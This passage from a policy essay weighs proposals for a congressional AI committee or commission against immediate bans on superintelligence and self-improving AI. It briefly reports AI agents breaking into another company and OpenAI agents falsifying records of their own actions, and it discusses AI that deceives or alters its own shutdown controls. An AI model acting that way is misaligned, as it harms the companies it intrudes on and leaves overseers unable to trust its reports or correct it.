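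Duplication is a bigger problem for Baird's commission, because the House task force and California's working group have already addressed several of her questions. Both reported, however, before AI agents had broken into another company. A new commission would save time by starting from the points on which those reports agree, such as incident reporting, and using its six months for the questions they left open.

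Another group of critics thinks Congress needs permanent experts more than another temporary panel. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) called for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. Van Hollen also wants this. The office would serve every committee, so it would not compete with any of them, and members could also use it for later technologies. But it would take time to hire people who could earn far more at an AI company. The old office also only studied questions for Congress, so someone else would still have to issue subpoenas and draft bills.

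### Delay

If a select committee started in January 2027 and took the six months Gallego estimates, its bills would be ready that July. By then, at the doubling rates the UN panel cites, leading AI systems could complete software tasks two to three times as long as in January. Six months is also a quarter of the time from January 2027 to the end of 2028, which is the end of the period in which Daniel Kokotajlo forecasts automated AI research. Gallego's estimate doesn't include the time needed to vote to create the committee, hire staff and pass its bills through both chambers.

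A new body can also be a way to avoid deciding, which is an obvious temptation for any party leader. According to Mesa, an AI program built by one of Jeffries's staff produced a memo after Coxon's resignation. The memo recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", and suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating Coxon's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. His office said he had not known about the program and had never used its material, so the memo is not evidence of his motives.

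The proposers mostly answer that Congress should act now and set up the new body at the same time. Baird would have the government immediately require independent reviewers inside AI companies and safety reviews of its own, while the commission worked on the rest. Van Hollen would bring existing bipartisan bills to a vote while a joint committee prepared the next ones. They can also point out that the ordinary legislative process has been slow. At the end of September, Everett and Gold reported that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the election.

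This is a good answer only if leaders do both. To make sure they do, they could hold, or at least schedule, a vote on the independent testing bills before the new committee's first hearing.

### Partisanship

Hickenlooper wrote that a select committee could help position Democrats as "the party Americans trust", which gave Republicans a reason to be suspicious. All the senators named here who proposed a new committee are Democrats, and the next presidential election is less than two years away. Republicans might expect such a committee to make a televised case against Trump's AI policy.

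Gallego tried to prevent this by asking for bipartisan leadership as well as membership. The House approved the select committee on China by 365 votes to 65, which shows that the parties can agree on such a body when they share a concern. They share some concerns about AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Thune is at least open to rules on AI.

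But a committee with equal numbers from each party can deadlock. In 2011 Congress set up a joint select committee on the federal deficit, with six Democrats and six Republicans. If a majority had agreed on a bill, both chambers would have had to vote on it without amendments, which is about as much power as such a committee can have. The members never agreed. A deadlock would do less harm to a joint committee on AI if the committee could publish evidence even when its members could not agree on a bill.

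### The case for a law first

Ohio Democrat Greg Landsman contrasted AI with the federal debt, which would take decades and great political courage to fix, and said of AI, "This is so straightforward." Don Beyer of Virginia led a group of House members from both parties who wanted to regulate AI immediately, as Common Dreams reported in *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026). For these members, another study would mostly repeat what witnesses have said since 2023.

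Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed the strictest bill. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban any AI system that exceeds human thinking across different fields or could destroy humanity. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until the department wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public.

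The bill would also ban systems with early signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. But OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions in July, so the bill might outlaw models that people already use if "deceive" is read strictly. Someone would have to define these terms much more precisely, and Congress has few people who could.

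Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill with a more limited ban, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to a summary reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the bill would forbid models from repeatedly improving themselves, or from changing their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved. The agency would license the training and release of the most capable models. Independent auditors inside every leading laboratory would report directly to the agency, and employees who disabled a kill switch could face criminal penalties. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance. When New York's council asked whether they had it, their representatives could not confirm that they did. Khanna based the bill on talks with AI safety groups, including METR, rather than on what AI executives wanted.

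Both bills would also create a new body, but one with the power to give orders. Their sponsors therefore disagree with Gallego and Baird mostly about whether Congress should impose a ban before or after a detailed study. Acting first makes sense if the danger is close and officials can lift the ban later, as Khanna's bill would allow. It is riskier if the ban is permanent and its terms are still vague. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

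Democrats are also split between seeking a compromise with Republicans and demanding sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's June article *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Lieu told the Miami Herald that he shared his colleague Lori Trahan's sense of urgency but that "you have to build a consensus" first.

They are closer on at least one measure. Gallego, Hickenlooper, Van Hollen and Khanna have all proposed or considered a ban on AI that improves itself without human control. An early bill could propose this ban, though lawmakers would have to decide how much of the work people must still do, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. The bill would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

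### The case for neither

Trump regards AI development as a race that the United States is winning. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the UN General Assembly in September, where he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. On this view, a pause would give up the country's lead over China, and a new committee would be the first step toward a pause. Trump prefers to let companies police themselves under the commitment their executives signed at the White House. People who think existing laws are adequate can also argue that courts have hardly begun to apply them to AI agents.

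The worry about China counts against the Sanders–Casar pause, which would not wait for an international agreement. It is a weak objection to a select committee, because demanding test records and questioning executives would hardly slow AI companies down. Trump's argument also depends on whoever builds superintelligence first being able to control it, and a committee could usefully ask the companies for evidence of this.
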